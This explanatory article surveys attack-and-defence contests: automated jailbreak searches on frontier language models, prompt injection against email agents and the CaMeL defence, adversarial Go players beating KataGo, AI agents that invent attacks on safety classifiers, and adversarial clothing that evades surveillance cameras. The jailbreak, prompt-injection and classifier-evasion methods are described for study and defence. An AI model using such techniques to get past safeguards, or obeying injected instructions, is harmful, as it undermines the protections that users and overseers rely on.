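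Anthropic says that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours on its Fable 5 model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks were ones that a program kept revising in response to the model's answers.

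Even a jailbreak that isn't universal can cause trouble. The US government suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak, and Anthropic got it back on the market after two weeks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The attack certainly changed the defence, as Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the requests in question. Anthropic admits that this filter also flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine programming.

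This probably happened with hacking rather than biology because many users ask models to find bugs in their code, while few need detailed help with dangerous viruses. AISI suggests that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter annoys fewer people.

### A price for each model

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts and had a program recombine them in large numbers. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

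Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding an attack cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's program and has little skill. An expert may do better. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours, which would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour, although GPT-5.5 is an earlier model than the one FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and says that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

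All four models faced the same attacks, so differences in the attackers can't explain the gap between $58 and $14,000. According to FAR.AI, other companies already use defences against every weakness it found. Two developers have therefore made this kind of attack much more expensive, while the other two have left known weaknesses open.

An attacker who only wants an answer can use whichever model is easiest to break, as long as it is capable enough to help. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little to stop him if Grok 4.5 can answer the same question. They matter more when the best-protected model can do something the others can't yet. AISI expects such a lead to be temporary, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, but the delay gives governments and others time to prepare.

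### Limiting what an agent can do

Success is often easier to measure with a prompt injection than with a jailbreak. Suppose an agent, meaning an assistant that can act as well as write, can read and send a user's email. It opens a message from a stranger containing hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards them. Agents are vulnerable to this because the user's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which text it should obey.

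Most defences try to make the model better at telling instructions from data. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, proposed a system called CaMeL that instead limits what untrusted text can do.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Anna's address in his mail and send her a report. One language model is given only this request and writes a short program that searches the mail, extracts the address and sends the report to it. A second model reads the mail and extracts the address, but it can't send anything or add steps to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before the report goes out, the software checks rules about who may receive it. If the rules don't allow that address, the software stops or asks the user.

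Therefore, a stranger's message can no longer add a step such as forwarding the bank statements, however persuasive it is. It could still trick the second model into extracting the wrong address. The user then depends on the rules to catch the mistake, so somebody has to write good ones. CaMeL also doesn't stop a message from causing a false summary when the user asks only for a summary.

A redesign like this can end the arms race for the attacks it covers. Better wording doesn't help the attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising his instructions. But in its designers' tests, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. It has particular trouble when the right next step depends on what a message says, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list. Prompt injections exploit this same reliance on the content of messages.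 CaMeL also needs more computing power, and users who get too many requests for approval may start approving them without reading them.

Neither OpenAI nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects a complete solution to prompt injection for general-purpose agents. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Centre argued in the same month that it may be worse than SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which parts of the input are commands and which are data. Language models make no such distinction internally, so the Centre advises designers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do.

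## What happens when attackers and defenders take turns in an experiment?

After most of the defences in the last two chapters were published, somebody else broke them, and few of their designers returned with an improved version for others to attack. In an experiment, researchers can make both sides move repeatedly, measure how much effort each move takes, and keep every old version to test against the new ones. One of the fullest records of such a contest comes from the board game Go.

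### A bad player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a program that anyone can download, plays much better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead before choosing a move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program looks at before each move.

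In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's parameters.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a new attacker against the patched program.

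The new attacker found a different weakness. This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, as an amateur would, but it doesn't detect the danger until too late. This "cyclic" attack won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

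The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses easily to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Some researchers had expected circles like this to become rare among very strong players. Human experts have also learned the attacker's trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

### Three ways to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack by making the program start a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions like those the attack produces. Later versions defended well against the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version.

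In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's defence, a longer training process of their own, and a program with a different kind of network. They trained new attackers against each. The table shows how often the best cyclic attackers won. The last column compares the total computing that went into the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the total for its target.

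| Target | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 97% | not given | 10% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 47% | not given | 13% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
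| Program with a different kind of network | not given | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack on the December 2023 version. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents KataGo from taking them back. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman, but did worse when KataGo searched further.

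In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded by retraining the attacker from May 2023, which produced the one that beat the May 2024 version 75% of the time. The retraining took about 290 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 chip). KataGo had trained for about 8,000 GPU-days between December and May, though nearly all of that was ordinary practice. An attacker who had kept an old program could therefore catch up with fairly little computation.

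### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training used only a few positions chosen by hand. In their own version, Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker until it stopped improving. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker against it. They repeated this process nine times.

The researchers kept every version, so they could test old and new attacks against old and new defences. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. Each attacker generally did well against older versions of KataGo too. This looks more like escalation than the cycles that Simione and Nolfi describe, where an abandoned strategy starts working again.

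The final KataGo still lost 42% of games to the final attacker at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also tested it against two new attackers that had not trained through the successive rounds. The first started from an early version of the original attacker. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the original had won 97% against the undefended KataGo. The second started from the finished original and won 91% at 512 visits after 2,434 GPU-days, including the 2,223 used to train the original. It also failed when KataGo searched much further.

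Whether attacks became harder depends on how much KataGo searches. At 4,096 visits, an attacker with roughly the original budget now fails, which is consistent with attack and defence driving each other forward. At low search, one of the new attackers learned to win sooner than the original had. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 KataGo won 66% of its games against the hardened version when both used 4,096 visits.

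All nine attackers used some form of the cyclic attack. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo learned to counter the versions it had faced but not the general idea, which people can explain to a beginner.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu suspected that this made it misjudge groups that were too large. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker, which had never played the new program, beat it in 2.5% of games, and a retrained attacker won 78%. The convolutional design is therefore an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that only meets opponents that play as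 it does may never explore the positions where it is weak.

They conclude that the balance favours attackers, who needed much less computing than KataGo's whole training. But that training included learning to play Go, which Wu would have needed to do anyway. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist the attacks already found.

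### Simulated attackers and defenders of image classifiers

In Go, each program trained against a frozen opponent. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) instead simulates attackers and defenders of image classifiers taking turns. Either side can keep a fixed strategy, act at random, or learn from the results.

In the first experiment, the defender had up to six networks and chose one at random to answer each query. The attacker had full access to them and took one gradient step per turn, for up to 20 turns. The attacker generally won, and adversarial training delayed this only slightly. The networks' gradients pointed in similar directions, so a step that helped against one usually helped against the others. The experiment shows that switching randomly between similar networks is a weak defence, but it doesn't show what would happen if both sides adapted, because this defender never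 learned anything.

In Ares, the defender must also answer truthfully, because it can't be sure whether a query comes from an attacker or an honest user. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) dropped this rule and let the defender mislead anyone it suspected of attacking.

The attacker sees only the label the classifier gives each picture. He starts with a picture that already has the label he wants, perhaps a dog, and gradually makes it more like his own picture of a cat while keeping the label "dog". On CIFAR-10, the two pictures start about 20 apart, measured the same way as in randomised smoothing. The attack succeeds if he gets within 3 of the cat using at most 5,000 queries. A change of 3, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 14 levels out of 255.

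The attacker's queries can be recognised because each picture resembles earlier ones. The defender uses a second network to measure how similar a new picture is to the last query he judged suspicious. If the two are close enough, he returns the classifier's second choice of label. This false label misleads the attacker without revealing that he has been noticed, as a refusal to answer would.

Both the attacker and the defender can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn rewards. The attacker learns how large its steps should be and, in later rounds, how to transform its pictures so that they look less alike. The defender learns how similar two pictures must be before it gives a false answer. The table shows the success rates of two attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, one that makes educated guesses and one that estimates the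 gradient from its queries.

| Attacker | Defender | Guessing attack | Gradient-estimating attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | No defence | 5% | 100% |
| Learns | No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed threshold | 0% | 7% |
| Learns | Fixed threshold | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Learns | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Frozen after learning | 30% | 2% |
| Frozen after learning | Learns again | 0% | 0% |
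| Both learn at once, best run for the attacker | | 5% | 23% |
| Both learn at once, best run for the defender | | 0% | 1% |

The success rate rises when the attacker learns last and falls when the defender does, as in the game between the spammer and the filter's owner. But the attacker gains less from learning last as the contest continues. Attackers succeeded 93% and 85% of the time against the fixed threshold, but only 30% and 2% of the time against the trained defence. On handwritten digits, attackers who learned last still succeeded 39% and 36% of the time against the trained defence. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues interpret the levelling off as an equilibrium for each attack and dataset, but this interpretation is tentative because they tested only 100 attacks in each case and only a few rounds.

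Adversarial training made little difference in the same tests. Without the misleading answers, both attacks still succeeded every time after learning, though they often needed more queries or larger changes. Giving misleading answers to suspicious users hardly affected honest ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within half a percentage point of the original 91.7%, though it might fall further if honest users often sent several photographs of the same object.

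In further tests, a defence did much better after training against the specific attack it faced. OARS is an existing attack designed to get past Blacklight, a defence that rejects similar queries. Using the gradient-estimating method, OARS succeeded 50% of the time against both Blacklight and the new defence, which had trained against a different attacker. After the new defence trained against OARS, the attack's success rate against it fell to 5%.

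The defence works only against attackers who send many related queries. An attacker who makes the picture on his own model and sends it once gives the defence no related queries to detect. The learning was also limited to settings the researchers had chosen in advance, so the attacker could adjust the size of his steps but couldn't invent a new kind of attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues considered inventing new attacks too difficult to automate.

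### One language model plays both sides

A language model can invent a wider range of attacks, because it can write any message. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model to attack itself and defend against those attacks.

Each round starts with a short request, which is harmful half the time. A harmful request might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. The model first plays the attacker, rewriting the request to disguise a harmful one or make a harmless one look suspicious. It then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request. It can reason privately in both roles, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

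Another model then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. Without the penalty for refusing harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker's score on each of these measures is the defender's with the sign reversed, so the attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

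The attacker earns extra points if a harmful request stays harmful after rewriting and a harmless one stays harmless. Both roles also earn points for keeping their private reasoning separate from their answers.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, every answer is safe in the judge's opinion. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. If some message produced an answer that scored below zero, the attacker would send it and the defender could do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues accept that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

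They tried the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest originally gave harmful answers to 74% of one set of disguised requests. Training it on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51%, and training it against itself reduced it to 37%. The requests used in training came from a different part of the same collection as these test requests. On a set of well-known jailbreaks, both methods reduced the rate from 22% to about 10%.

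The defender's progress also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, it used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the defender kept learning, the attacker used several tactics, none of which made up more than 30% of its attacks. A defender that fixes its weaknesses forces the attacker to look for others, as the arms-race idea predicts.

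However, the models were still vulnerable to some attackers they had not trained against. Liu and colleagues tested them with PAIR, a program that keeps revising a single message, and X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several messages. For the largest model, PAIR's success rate fell from 22% to 11%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 76% to 66%. For the two smaller models tested, X-Teaming's rate fell from 88% to 80% for one and to 62% for the other.

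One likely reason is that the attacker in training could send only one message, so the defender never practised a long conversation. The same model also played both roles, so it got no practice resisting tricks that it never produced as the attacker. The judge's errors left another gap in the training, because the attacker earned nothing for drawing out a harmful answer that the judge accepted. Replacing the judge with a newer one improved most of the safety scores slightly.

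KataGo had the same problem on a much larger scale. It had trained for more than 21,000 GPU-days, almost entirely against itself, when Wang and colleagues beat it with a player that loses to amateurs. This happened even though, in theory, ideal self-play in such games also leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

### AI agents that break defences

Experts still design most of the attacks on published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could design such attacks against defences for image classifiers.

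They collected 51 working versions of defences from published research, along with 24 from a course that teaches people how to attack defences. The course versions used real methods but had short, tidy code. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures and had to write a program that altered the pictures within the usual limits. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. This standard is demanding for some defences, such as Mądry's network, which would not count as broken because it keeps just over half its normal accuracy under attack.

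An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of the real ones. Testing only on the course defences would therefore have exaggerated how useful the agents were and made the older one look better, even though it broke fewer real defences.

Most failures came before the attack itself. The agent had to complete four stages in order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the classifier for 31 of the 51 real defences, got useful gradients from it for 22, made a one-step attack work for 13, and extended the attack to many steps for 11. It often struggled with complicated code that processed the picture before classification. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because they kept calling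 functions that didn't exist in that version.

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so every designer could afford to try one. A failed attempt by one of these agents was weak evidence that a defence was secure. These prices and success rates are from early 2025, and current agents may do much better.

A year later, agents were inventing attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent starts with a library of existing attacks on language models, their past results, and a program that scores new methods using a fixed amount of computing. The agent writes a new attack, tests it, adds it to the library, and repeats the process without human help.

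The agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether content is allowed. Its best attacks succeeded on up to 80% of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that it had not used during development, while no existing method exceeded 50%. In other runs, the agent developed attacks by making unrelated models produce randomly chosen text. These attacks also worked as prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections.

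This partly answers the complaint in *Position* that automatic attacks on language models are weak, but the agent had white-box access. Against closed models, its attacks would have to transfer from models it can inspect.

### Does automation help both sides equally?

Developing attacks is easier to automate than developing defences, because attacks are easier to score. A program can run an attack and count how often it succeeds. A defence's score depends on the best attack anyone will find, which nobody knows in advance. If an agent improved a defence against thirty known attacks, the result might stop all thirty but fail against a new one. The agent would also have to check that the defended system still worked well for ordinary users.

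Designers can avoid part of this problem by running the attacking agents themselves. *Claudini* recommends testing every new defence with at least an automated search for attacks. Designers have full access to their own models and can run the search before release, while outsiders usually start later and with less information. Finding attacks took most of the computing in the nine rounds of Go, so cheaper attacks would have saved the defender a lot of money too.

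Attackers may still save a larger share of their costs than defenders. Suppose it costs €1,000 to find a weakness and €50 to fix it. A defender who wants to find and fix 100 weaknesses pays €105,000, while an attacker who needs only one pays €1,000. If agents reduce the cost of finding a weakness to €10, the defender pays €6,000 and the attacker €10. The defender's costs fall by 94% and the attacker's by 99%, because the cost of fixing hasn't changed. This invented example assumes that the weaknesses left after the repairs are no harder to find.

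The result depends on how much each repair covers. If one fix stops a whole family of attacks, the defender may need only a few, and finding the next attack will take more compute. KataGo's repairs were much narrower. It learned to resist one form of the cyclic attack after another, but when it used little search, a new attacker could still find another form with less compute than the original attack had taken.

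## Can people hide from cameras that use AI?

KataGo's attackers could play against it as often as they liked, but someone who walks past a street camera usually doesn't know what software it uses, and never finds out whether it detected them. Artists, researchers and clothing companies have been designing ways to hide from such cameras since at least 2010. Most of the evidence on how well the designs work comes from the people who made them.

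### Detecting, recognising and recording

A camera system may detect that a person or car is present, recognise which person or car it is, and record footage that a human can watch.

A camera can record people without detecting or recognising them. To detect people, the software draws a box around anything that looks like a person and gives the box a confidence score. It ignores boxes that score below a set threshold. To recognise somebody, it turns the face into a list of numbers and compares this with the lists for stored photographs. If two lists are similar enough, it reports a match.

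An adversarial pattern affects only the software. A shirt that pushes the detector's confidence score below the threshold may keep its wearer out of the system's alerts and searches. If the system looks for faces only inside the boxes the detector draws around people, the shirt also protects him from face recognition. But a guard watching the screen will still see him. If the system keeps the footage, the police can search it a year later with better software, which may detect him despite the shirt.

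### From face paint to T-shirts

Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, hairstyles and makeup that hid faces from detection software, at New York University in 2010. It targeted the Viola-Jones method, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's blog post. That method looks for simple patterns of light and dark, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks below them, and rejects part of a picture as soon as that part fails one round of checks. Makeup that disturbed a few of these patterns could therefore hide the whole face.

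Harvey now warns that the looks no longer work, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. Newer detectors are neural networks, which learn many features of a face and can find it when some are missing. Face recognition has changed in the same way. Modern recognisers use the entire face and still work well when something covers its most important parts, according to *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026).

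The Viola-Jones method often missed faces that were turned away or badly lit, so developers would have had good reason to replace it even if nobody had worn CV Dazzle makeup. The makeup may therefore have become useless without causing any improvement in detectors.

Harvey's later HyperFace scarf instead shows the software many false faces. He told LAist, a Californian news outlet, that the wearer's real face should then "blend into the background of fake faces". Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes a similar approach to number plates by the designer Kate Rose. She printed dresses and shirts with imitation plates, some of which spell out the privacy clause of the American constitution. The clothes are meant to make plate readers collect useless data, and they don't hide the wearer.

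In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition by printing coloured patterns and sticking them onto spectacle frames. They had white-box access to the recognisers and took their photographs indoors. A recogniser identified a man in the group who wore one pair as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the pictures. Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider such results significant, but say that they depend on how the camera captures the face and that ordinary users would struggle to make good enough copies of the glasses.

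In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium designed a printed square that a person could hold in front of the body to avoid detection by YOLOv2, a detector that anyone can download. When they added the square to photographs digitally, YOLOv2 still found about a quarter of the people. They also showed the printed version working on video, and hoped that simulating cloth more accurately would let them put the pattern on a T-shirt.

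Kaidi Xu and colleagues made such a T-shirt soon afterwards by modelling how fabric wrinkles when the wearer moves. It evaded YOLOv2 74% of the time in digital tests and in 57% of the frames of real video, compared with 18% of frames for the best earlier method.

That is still not much use to someone who wants to hide. A camera may film a passer-by for several seconds, and one detection can be enough. If each frame were an independent trial, a shirt that works in 57% of frames would hide its wearer for ten frames in a row about 0.4% of the time. Even a shirt that works in 99% of frames would hide him for ten seconds, at 25 frames a second, only about 8% of the time. The wearer's real odds are better because neighbouring frames look alike, and some systems may ignore a detection that lasts only one frame, but a camera will still eventually detect him if the pattern fails whenever he turns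 sideways.

### Better clothes

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) optimises a clothing pattern over whole video sequences. It reports success rates of roughly 60% to 86% per sequence, depending on the detector, in tests with 200 clips of real clothes. Three earlier designs mostly stayed below 50%. The clothes in *AdvTiles* (2026) evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most angles as the wearer turned through a full circle. An earlier design did well at some angles and badly at others, and ordinary camouflage hardly worked at all.

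Defences often fail against these clothes. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that several defences against printed patches failed when the patch was enlarged. They then made one set of clothes that covered much of the body. In physical tests, it evaded an undefended detector 96% of the time and each of nine defended versions at least 64% of the time. All nine used the same underlying detector, Faster R-CNN, which makes a single design more likely to beat them all.

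A defender may be able to look for the patch instead of the person. Braunegg et al. (2020), in *APRICOT*, showed that software can find adversarial patches, even when it looks only for anything unusual in a picture. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* similarly found that a patch may fool the detector in images taken from above but is itself easy to find. A system could then alert a guard to anyone in a strange shirt, though it would also flag some people who wear one only because they like it.

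Most people who wear clothes designed to hide them from AI cameras won't know which detector they face. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) measures how much this matters for heat cameras. In simulation, a pattern developed against one detector, YOLOv9, succeeded 58% of the time against the closely related YOLOv8 but only 40% against Cascade R-CNN, which has a different design. Developing the pattern against several detectors at once raised these rates to 80% and 70%, so a designer can partly make up for not knowing the target.

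The camera's owner can respond by combining different sensors, as RAND, an American research organisation, recommends to the US Department of Defense. RAND also found that attacks of this kind are hard to design and deploy, and that there are often cheaper and more practical ways to hide. But combining sensors doesn't always work. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that clothes worn by five volunteers evaded several detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a heat camera.

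In all these studies, the researchers tested their own designs. The results suggest that attackers have improved a great deal since 2019, but the studies used different detectors and measures, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### Painting the face

Hiding the body doesn't help against a system that detects faces directly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched for simple face-paint patterns, either stripes or chevrons, that would stop face recognition and work for anybody. Earlier makeup attacks needed a new design for each user.

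They first tested the patterns by adding them to photographs digitally. The table shows how often four recognisers still identified people when the researchers had optimised the chevrons against FaceNet alone.

| Recogniser | Paint in any colour | Paint in a limited set of colours |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| TransFace | 36.4% | 70.8% |
| IResNet50, trained on artificial faces | 55.5% | 70.5% |
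| IResNet50, trained on real faces | 57.9% | 83.1% |

The paint almost completely defeated FaceNet but worked much less well against the other three recognisers, especially with the limited colours. None of those three fell below 70% with any pattern in those colours, even the patterns that the researchers optimised against them.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues then tested three patterns on 20 people, in 1,120 photographs. The paint was less effective than their simulations had predicted, though the simulations usually ranked the patterns and the recognisers in the right order. This is an unusually large physical test for the field, and its results show why we should discount claims that rest on digital tests alone.

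### The Toyota at Def Con

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, presented a project called noRecognition at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and the YouTube channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock Safety camera. Flock has 120,000 cameras in 49 American states, according to Hindustan Times' *Flock Cameras Are Spreading Across America*. The cameras read number plates and record features such as dents and bumper stickers.

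Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher, tested whether a patterned wrap could hide a Toyota from a camera that uses AI. "We proved it was effective," he said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He says the camera saw the car but did not classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) points out that this was a single test. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports that Swearingen hasn't published the camera's logs and that nobody independent has audited the result.

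Donut Media's video, released about three weeks later, showed how much work the trick had taken. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera classified the bare Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows.

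Windows help make a car recognisable, so covering them might lower the score whatever the covering looks like. Putting a plain wrap over the same areas would test this. *DarkCogswell* describes a similar check in the project's digital clothing tests, where Swearingen compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size. Without a plain-wrap test on the Yaris, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the pattern.

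A single miss isn't strong evidence, because these cameras also make mistakes with ordinary cars. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites Roseville, California, which reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time.

Swearingen says a Flock camera saves a picture only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. If so, a pattern that prevents detection also stops the camera from saving a picture, although Assodigitale reports that the system did keep video of the Yaris. A threshold that high would also make the attacker's task easier, since he needs to lower the confidence score only from 90% to below 75%. Flock could lower the threshold without retraining anything, but its cameras would then save more pictures of things that aren't vehicles.

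The project's figures for clothing come from Swearingen too. He says he has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat each of eleven models. The published results don't support Jalopnik's conclusion that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, police body cameras and devices that run the face-recognition software Clearview AI. Assodigitale explains that the project simulates the printing and the photography, with white-box access to each model. Against a detector taken from a real camera, the best pattern worked in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%.

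No single pattern beats all eleven models, which is unsurprising because it would have to interfere with several tasks at once. *DarkCogswell* lists the models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that beating one model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is now looking for a pattern that works on many.

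### A new shirt for every update

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, is more cautious about what his shirt can do. He designed it after the city's police installed their first object-recognition cameras, at the underground station Kottbusser Tor. Because the police won't say which software the cameras use, he developed the pattern using his own camera and YOLO, the family of detectors that includes the one Thys attacked.

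In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the journalist Jason Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt on that camera. The box marked "PERSON" disappeared each time he held the shirt in front of him and came back each time he took it away. His test is better evidence than the designer's word, but it shows only that the shirt works on the model Weckert designed it for. Weckert says he can't promise it will work at Kottbusser Tor.

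He also expects each pattern to stop working, so he plans to release a new one whenever a new version of YOLO appears. Keeping up costs the wearers more than the cameras' owners, because a company can send one software update to thousands of cameras, while every wearer has to buy another shirt. Bluewin's *Are AI cameras overwhelmed by outfits like these?* lists prices from €35 for a T-shirt by the German label Urban Privacy to €560 and up for knitwear by the Italian label Cap_able. Harvey, after 16 years of such work, calls technical camouflage a stopgap.

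But owners have to install the updates. According to *DarkCogswell*, the detector that Swearingen took from a real camera was a version of YOLOv5, which first came out in 2020. If many cameras run software that old, a shirt may keep fooling them for years.

Swearingen tries to slow the updates by keeping his strongest patterns off the internet, so that camera makers can't train on them. He is also selling clothes in runs of 50 items, each with its own pattern. A company that buys one shirt and trains its detector to recognise it may still miss the others. Graham-Cumming, by contrast, published his attack on his own spam filter so that people could repair it. Swearingen's secrecy serves his customers, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether his strongest patterns work.

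A unique pattern also carries a risk, because it identifies the wearer to anyone who has seen it before. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, cites reports that American police have searched Flock's footage for people by description, such as "person on skateboard". If the software detects the wearer of a one-off shirt even once, police can search for that person by describing the shirt.

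### What the law allows

Laws on hiding from cameras are strictest for number plates. In October 2025, Florida made it a crime, punishable by up to 60 days in jail, to put anything on a plate that interferes with reading or recording it. Benn Jordan, a security researcher and YouTuber, had shown a clear sticker that confuses plate-reading software but leaves the plate readable to people. Such a sticker is probably still illegal in Florida, because the law covers recording as well as legibility.

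Wrapping the rest of the car is usually less of a problem. According to Centrum.cz, Czech law doesn't directly forbid an adversarial pattern on the bodywork, but the owner has to register a change of colour within ten days. The front side windows must also let through at least 70% of the light, so the Yaris with its side windows covered would be illegal to drive there.

Laws on masks mostly concern the face. France has banned face coverings in public places since 2011, with exceptions for purposes such as health, sport and festivals. German federal law forbids people at outdoor demonstrations from dressing in a way meant to prevent their identification. A printed shirt leaves the face visible, so it would normally be legal under the French law. Face paint is riskier at a German demonstration, because it is meant to prevent identification.

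Few laws seem to mention adversarial clothing itself, perhaps because it hasn't caused the police much trouble. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* reports that Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects governments to consider banning the clothes if they work.

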